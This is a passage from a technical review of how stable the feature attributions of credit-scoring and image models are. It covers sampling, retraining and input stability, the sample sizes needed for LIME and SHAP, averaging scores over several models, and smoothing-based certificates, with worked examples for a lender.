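| Correlation 0.9, 5% missing, depending on the missing values themselves | 18 |
| Correlation 0.9, 10% missing at random | 20 |

They attribute the effect of class imbalance to the small number of rows in the minority class, which leaves more models that fit almost equally well. The size of this effect can be roughly estimated from logistic regression. If the features explain little of the outcome, the information per row is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of the minority class. A ratio of 1:3 is then equivalent to losing 25% of the rows from a balanced dataset, and a ratio of 1:20 to losing 82%.

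Counting pairs above a threshold can exaggerate a moderate change, which may explain how losing 25% of the rows raised the count of unstable pairs from 7 to 19. If "unstable" means a flip rate above 10%, as in the paper's survey of 77 datasets, that loss would move a pair across the threshold by raising its flip rate from 9% to about 14%. The highest flip rate in the experiment rose only from 48% to 52%, but 52% is the maximum possible with 30 models. A predictor should therefore use the flip rates instead of the count.

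Missing values also reduce the information in the data. With ten features and 10% of values missing independently, 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of rows are complete. The effect depends on how the model handles incomplete rows. With 20% of values missing, all 20 pairs were unstable under all three patterns of missingness.

The settings of a boosted-tree model affected the flip rate less than the correlation between features did. Caraker and colleagues tested 27 combinations of the number of trees, tree depth and learning rate. The number of trees had the largest effect of the three, changing the flip rate by 2.2 percentage points. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the lowest flip rate among the combinations from 38.7% to 47.2%.

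But correlation is not always enough to predict stability. In another experiment, they simulated time series and calculated several features from each, such as moving averages. Features from the same series had an average flip rate of 9.2%, while features from different groups of series had 13.9%. One possible explanation is that many of the less correlated features were about equally important, since the flip rate also depends on the gap between the true scores.

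The choice of outcome measure also matters in an experiment on newsgroup posts. Across 50 boosted-tree models that used word frequencies, the attributions had an average rank correlation of 0.905, and only two pairs of words had a flip rate above 10%. Yet the most important word was unstable in 60% of the documents. A predictor trained on rank correlations would not reveal this instability.

Hwang and colleagues compared two small datasets with two large ones, but the datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of sample size. Neither this comparison nor the simulated retraining with added noise gives a coefficient a lender could use.

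### A small test on left-out data

None of these studies tests a predictor of attribution stability on datasets or architectures that it wasn't fitted to. The *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* does not include such a test, but its detailed scores allow a simple version. For the 96 combinations with rotation or noise, this version forecasts each score as the average of the corresponding scores for the other architectures, datasets or methods.

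| Left out | Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| One architecture | Average of the other three | 0.03 |
| One dataset | Average of the other two | 0.11 |
| One attribution method | Average of the other three | 0.13 |

Forecasts for a new architecture are fairly accurate relative to the range of scores, which run from 0.27 to 0.92, even though they use no information about that architecture. Forecasts for a new dataset are much worse. When CIFAR-10 is left out, all 32 forecasts are too high, by 0.16 on average.

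A lender choosing between architectures needs to know which is more stable, and these averages don't show that. If the lender predicts the order of each pair on COCO from their order on ImageNet, the prediction is correct for 19 of the 22 untied pairs with Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP. With Grad-CAM and LIME, it is correct for 11 of 22, which is no better than guessing. For example, with Grad-CAM under noise, ViT-B/16 is the least stable network on ImageNet and the most stable on COCO.

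The good result for the two gradient-based methods may be optimistic, because many of the differences are small and all come from only four networks. The networks also kept the same pretrained weights on both datasets, except in the output layer, so the test does not show whether the order would stay the same after a new training run.

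## Measuring stability after training and before release

Once a lender has trained a model, it can measure stability directly instead of inferring it from other people's networks. Rerunning the attribution method measures sampling stability, training a few more copies of the model measures retraining stability, and perturbing held-out applicants' data measures input stability. These tests require anywhere from seconds per applicant to dozens of training runs.

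### How many samples LIME and SHAP need

LIME and KernelSHAP (the sampling version of SHAP) compute each score from n random samples, and the variance of the score is proportional to 1/n. A small pilot run is therefore enough to estimate how many samples a given accuracy requires.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, apply this to LIME's choice of features. LIME often selects features one at a time, each time adding the feature most correlated with whatever the earlier ones leave unexplained. Each correlation is an average over the n samples, so by the central limit theorem the gap between two candidates is approximately normal with variance s²/n, where s is the standard deviation of one sample's contribution to the gap. A second run has its own error, which doubles the variance of the difference between the two runs. If the pilot finds a gap g, a rerun reverses the order with probability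 of about

Φ(−g√n / (√2 s)).

The lender needs 2 × 1.645² × s²/g² samples for a rerun of the same size to reverse the order only 5% of the time. If a pilot with 1,000 samples gives g = 0.02 and s = 0.5, a rerun of the pilot would reverse the order 19% of the time, and reducing that to 5% would take about 3,400 samples.

This estimate is rough because the pilot's gap has a standard error of 0.016. If the true gap is 0.01, the lender needs about 13,500 samples. Zhou and colleagues therefore draw the extra samples and repeat the test until it passes or they reach a cap. They need the cap because no number of samples can separate two equally important features. They test only the two leading candidates at each step and do not correct for repeated testing, so some pairs will pass by luck.

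In one experiment, LIME and S-LIME were each run 20 times on a random forest's prediction for a breast cancer case. With 1,000 samples per run, LIME's top feature matched in 61% of pairs of runs. S-LIME could use up to 10,000 samples, and its top feature always matched, though fifth place still varied between two features with similar effects. For a recurrent network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs, the average overlap between runs in LIME's top five features was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another. S-LIME, with a cap of 100,000 samples, raised these values to 1.0 and 0.78. These comparisons show that more samples help, but not how much of the gain comes from the test S-LIME uses to set the number of samples, because LIME was never run with the higher limits.

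Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, calculate the sample size for a given error in each score instead. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, treat the local linear fit as a Bayesian regression and attach an interval to every score. If each feature is present in half of the samples at random, it has a variance of 1/4, and the usual regression formula gives

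Var(score) ≈ 4s² / (π̄N).

For a 95% interval of ±W, the lender needs N = 4s² / (π̄(W/1.96)²) samples, where s² is the weighted mean squared error of the linear fit and π̄ is the average weight of a sample. (The paper calls W the width of the interval, but its formula uses half the width.) If 200 pilot samples give s² = 0.05 and π̄ = 0.5, an interval of ±0.04 takes 960 samples, 760 more than the pilot.

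Because the model is deterministic, s² measures how badly a linear function of the present and absent features fits its outputs, not noise in them. The architecture affects sampling stability through s², since a model with strong interactions between features needs more samples than a nearly additive one. The number of samples needed also varies between inputs. For 100 images of the digit 4, Slack and colleagues estimated that each image needed between 200 and 5,000 extra samples at the lowest level of certainty they tested, and between 200 and 20,000 at higher levels. Using the same number for every applicant would therefore waste computation on some and give others unreliable scores.

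The intervals obtained with the estimated sample sizes matched the requested intervals on average. The 95% intervals from 100 samples contained the score from 10,000 samples between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time for BayesLIME and between 87.9% and 98.4% of the time for BayesSHAP. When each evaluation of the model takes a lot of computation, choosing the samples about which the current fit is least certain reduces the number needed. On photographs of French bulldogs, this stabilized the fit within a few hundred evaluations, while random sampling took more than 1,000.

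*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) proposes stopping sampling when the largest standard deviation of any score is a small fraction, such as 1%, of the range between the highest and lowest scores. Suppose a model with 23 features gives income a score of −0.30, credit score −0.25, and the highest-scoring feature +0.05. After 1,000 samples, each score has a standard deviation of 0.02. The rule requires 0.0035, which would take about 1,000 × (0.02/0.0035)² ≈ 33,000 samples. But a lender that reports only the main reason, income, could stop at 1,000. If the errors are independent, the 0.05 gap between income and credit score has a standard deviation of 0.028, so credit score would rank ahead of income in less than 4% of runs.

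Theoretical bounds also give sample sizes without a pilot run, but these are far larger. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that LIME's scores are close to their limit when the number of samples is of order d⁷/ε², where d is the number of image regions and ε the error. For 20 regions and an error of 0.1, this is about 10¹¹, not counting factors that depend on the sampling weights and the confidence level. A bound in *GLIME* (2023) includes a factor of 2^(4d), which is about 10²⁴ for d = 20. Both bounds hold for every model with bounded outputs, so the lender could calculate them before training, but they are too large to be useful for setting a budget. The pilot run gives a useful number because it measures how one model behaves around one applicant.

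### Separating sampling noise from training noise

The sample-size formulas do not include the variation between training runs. To compare this variation with the variation from the choice of background rows, Hwang and colleagues varied the explainer's seed, which selects those rows, separately from the model's seed. They made five runs for each, which gives ten pairs of runs per test case.

The separation is incomplete when SHAP also samples subsets of features, because the software's seed does not control that step. The budget of 1,024 subsets covers every subset of up to ten features, so the problem does not arise for KernelSHAP on three of the four datasets. The fourth, German Credit, has 16 features and 65,536 subsets, which exceeds the budget. Even when Hwang and colleagues used all 790 training rows as the background, about 9% to 13% of the comparisons for two neural networks had different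 top-three features.

Alice, the rejected applicant, shows why attribution scores can look stable when measured by distance even though the top-ranked features change. The model gave her a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. Her attribution scores over five runs were as follows.

| Feature | Median score | Range | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 |
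| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 |
| Existing credit lines | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 |

The median scores of savings and checking account differ by only 0.005. If the two features exchanged these scores, Alice would have a different main reason, but the vector would move by a Euclidean distance of 0.007. Hwang and colleagues' reference for randomly assigned scores is far larger, about 0.13 for this dataset by their formula. Their reference for the top three features is so low that replacing a single feature exceeds it. The test is therefore much stricter for the top three features than for the vector, which explains part of the contrast between the two measures. A lender can avoid this problem by first deciding which change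 would matter to an applicant, then counting how often it happens.

Using more background rows makes attributions more stable, but only slowly. For a transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed in 49% of comparisons with 100 background rows and still differed in 19% with 1,600. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution over several runs instead of a single explanation. For Alice, no feature was in the top three in more than three of the five runs, so naming three main reasons would be misleading.

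### Testing the ranking over several training runs

On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, Caraker and colleagues found that bootstrapping SHAP on one model left the flip rate at 19%, while averaging over 25 models reduced it to 4%.

They test each pair of features by training M models, usually five, and computing the difference between the two features' global scores in each. If the mean difference is D and its standard deviation is s, the test statistic is

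Z = |D| / (s/√M).

A pair counts as unstable if Z is below 1.96. On the Wisconsin breast cancer data, the test flagged 47 of 435 pairs, and all 47 had a flip rate above 10%. The correlation between Z and the flip rate was −0.89. Part of that correlation is automatic because Z and the flip rate come from the same scores, and even random scores gave a correlation of −0.56. Among the pairs with Z below 2, the correlation was only −0.53.

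Caraker and colleagues state that the misranking rate is at most about 2.5% when Z is at least 1.96, which is true of the average of the M models but not of the single model the lender deploys. By their formula, Φ(−Z/√M), a single model misranks a pair with Z = 1.96 and M = 5 with probability 19%, so two models disagree 31% of the time. To keep the misranking rate of a single model at 2.5%, the lender should require Z to be at least 1.96 × √5 ≈ 4.4. Training more models makes the original threshold easier to pass. With 50 models, a pair whose true gap is 0.3 standard deviations has an expected Z of about 2.1, although a single model still misranks it 38% of the time.

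The lender also has to decide what should vary between the models. When Caraker and colleagues used a new split into training and test data for each of 50 models, 162 of the 435 pairs were unstable. When they kept the split fixed and changed only the seed, 102 pairs were unstable. The smaller number is relevant if the lender wants to know how arbitrary its current model is, and the larger one if it plans to retrain on new data.

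One screen for tree ensembles needs only one model and compares how many of its trees use each feature. Suppose 60% of the trees split on income and 50% on the credit score. Each boosted tree depends on the earlier ones, so 100 trees with a learning rate of 0.1 count as about 74 independent ones. The difference of 0.10 has a standard error of √((0.24 + 0.25)/74) ≈ 0.08. This gives Z ≈ 1.2, so the screen flags the pair.

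The screen's 94% precision, reported in the paper's summary, comes from the breast cancer data alone, where 46 of the 49 pairs it flagged were unstable. On two datasets with many features, Ames and Communities, precision fell to between 48% and 67%. The low recall is a greater problem for the lender, because even on the breast cancer data the screen found only 27% of the unstable pairs. Caraker and colleagues advise that SHAP scores from a single model are reliable if the screen flags nothing, but the screen misses too many unstable pairs to support this conclusion.

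### How many models to average

If the lender decides to average the scores of M models, the formula for misranking gives the number it needs. Let Δ be the true gap between two features and σ the standard deviation of the gap across single models. Averaging reduces the standard deviation to σ/√M, so the average misranks the pair with probability Φ(−Δ√M/σ). This is at most 5% when Δ√M/σ is at least 1.645, or

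M ≥ 1.645² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 2.71σ²/Δ².

With σ three times Δ, M is 2.71 × 9 ≈ 24.4, so the lender needs 25 models. The misranking rate falls from 37% for a single model to 4.8% for the average. Two separate averages of 25 models would disagree 9% of the time, and reducing that to 5% takes 35 models per average.

Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating σ and the gap Δ from five models, which gives a very uncertain forecast. The estimated gap has a standard deviation of σ/√5, which in this example is larger than the gap. Even if the estimate of σ is exact, the forecast is 5 models when the gap estimate is one standard deviation too high, and about 210 when it is one standard deviation too low and so has the wrong sign. A five-model pilot therefore works well only for pairs whose order is already fairly clear.

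Their most difficult pair of features in the breast cancer data is the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei, which have a correlation of 0.98. The gap is about 0.15 standard deviations, so the formula gives 120 models. They report a flip rate of 45% with one model, 30% with 25, and zero with 50. But they trained only 50 models in total, so every average of 50 uses the same models and the flip rate has to be zero. By the formula, an average of 50 new models would still misrank the pair about 14% of the time.

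To save computation, they propose training 5 models first, adding 5 more if the screen flags any pairs, and training all 25 only for borderline cases. Based on a survey of 37 datasets, they expect this to take about 12 models on average. However, the screen has low recall, so relying on it at the start will miss many of the pairs that should be flagged.

An average over 25 models describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but an applicant is entitled to know why one particular model refused the loan. If that model relied mainly on the credit score and most of the others rely on income, the averaged explanation gives the wrong reason. The averaged scores may also no longer sum to the difference between the deployed model's prediction and the reference value. In the loan example, the deployed model's scores sum to −0.58. If the 25 models give the applicant an average probability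 of 0.18, compared with the deployed model's 0.12, and have the same reference value, the averaged scores sum to −0.52.

The lender can avoid this by deploying the average of the 25 models. SHAP scores are linear in the model, so with the same background data, the averaged scores are exactly the SHAP scores of the averaged prediction. These scores are faithful and more stable, but each prediction takes 25 times as much computation. If the lender keeps a single model, it can still use the other models to decide which features to report as tied. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting such features as a group, and giving the single model's scores with a warning when engineers need them for debugging.

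### Testing and certifying input stability

Engineers can test input stability by perturbing held-out inputs and measuring how well the attributions agree. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) define a robustness score for neural networks on tabular data in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*. The score, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the average agreement between an input's attribution and those of its perturbed copies. They insist that the copies should resemble real data. Independent noise on every feature could turn a 25-year-old loan applicant into one with 30 years of employment, and an unstable explanation for such a case would not matter to a lender.

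Each copy contributes a value between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of copies needed without a pilot run. With probability at least 1 − δ, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) independent copies are enough to estimate the average to within ε. For ε = δ = 0.05, this is 738. The same number works for a yes-or-no property, such as whether income stays among the top three features. If it stays there in all 738 copies, the lender can claim with 95% confidence that it would stay there for at least 95% of such perturbations. Like estimated probabilistic Lipschitzness, this guarantee covers typical changes but allows rare failures.

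Randomized smoothing can exclude all failures within a certain distance, but only for a modified attribution. Engineers add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each feature, compute the attribution of each noisy copy, and let the copies vote on the property. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy has the property. If the input moves by a distance r, p can fall no lower than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

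The proof covers the worst case, in which all inputs with the property lie on one side of a flat boundary and the input moves straight towards that boundary. The majority vote therefore cannot change as long as r is below σΦ⁻¹(p).

Since p is unknown, engineers replace it with a lower confidence limit. The table gives the radius at 99.9% confidence when all the copies agree.

| Noisy copies | Lower limit for p | Certified radius |
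|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.20σ |

For standardized features and noise with σ = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.246 if all 1,000 copies rank income in the top three. If only income changes and its standard deviation is $20,000, this is about $4,900. If 80% of the copies agree, the radius is only about 0.07, or $1,400. Using ten times as many copies increases the radius much less than adding noise would, but added noise also blurs the differences between applicants and may reduce agreement.

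The same approach gives pixel-level certificates for images, where the property is that a pixel belongs to the most important part of the attribution map. One set of noisy maps serves all the pixels, but the confidence level has to hold for all of them at once. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels and 1,000 maps, a simple correction for this reduces the radius from 2.46σ to 2.11σ for a pixel on which all the maps agree. Pixels on which the maps have no clear majority receive no certificate.

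These certificates require smoothing only the explanation, so the model's predictions and accuracy stay the same. Each certificate takes 1,000 attributions per input, which is manageable for gradients but can be prohibitive for KernelSHAP. Hwang and colleagues report a configuration in which KernelSHAP takes 24 hours to explain 9,000 cases, or about 10 seconds per case. At that rate, one certificate would take almost three hours.

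Multiplicative smoothing certifies that the features selected by an attribution are enough to determine the prediction, even if up to r other features are revealed. It replaces the model's output with its average over random masks that keep each feature with probability λ. Revealing r more features affects the output only for masks that keep at least one of them, which happens with probability at most rλ. The top class's lead over the next class therefore shrinks by at most 2rλ, and the prediction cannot change if r is less than the lead divided by 2λ. With λ = 1/8 and a lead of 0.6, the limit is 2.4, so the certificate covers any two more features.

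This method does change the predictions, and certifying a larger radius requires giving the model fewer features. Suppose an explanation selects 5 of 23 features, and the lender wants a certificate that covers the other 18. The advantage cannot exceed 1, so this bound requires λ below 1/36. The model would then receive fewer than one feature per mask on average, even with all 23 available, and could hardly be accurate.

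### Choosing a test

| Test | Inputs | Main computation | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-size calculation | One model and a pilot run | Hundreds to tens of thousands of model evaluations per applicant | Approximate error of a score, or chance that a rerun changes the order |
| Multi-model test | Training data and at least five models | Five training runs, or 25 and more for averaging | Estimated misranking rate for a new training run |
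| Smoothing certificate | One model, one input and a noise level | About 1,000 attributions per input, or many masked evaluations | No loss of the stated property within a radius, for the smoothed explanation or model |

None of the three can replace another, because each concerns a different kind of stability.

For a fixed model, the lender does not need to predict sampling or input stability before training, because it can measure them on held-out applicants, provided that these resemble the applicants the model will be used on. If the lender explains the model's output for 400 of them twice and counts how often the main reason changes, the result is accurate to within about 5 percentage points. At 10 seconds per explanation, this takes a little over two hours. General bounds on Lipschitz constants or curvature are far less accurate. Predicting retraining stability is also unnecessary when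 training takes minutes, as it does for most credit models, because training five or more models then takes less effort than making a doubtful forecast. A prediction from the dataset and the architecture is still useful when a single training run is expensive, when the lender has too many candidate designs to train them all, or when it has to decide how much data to collect.
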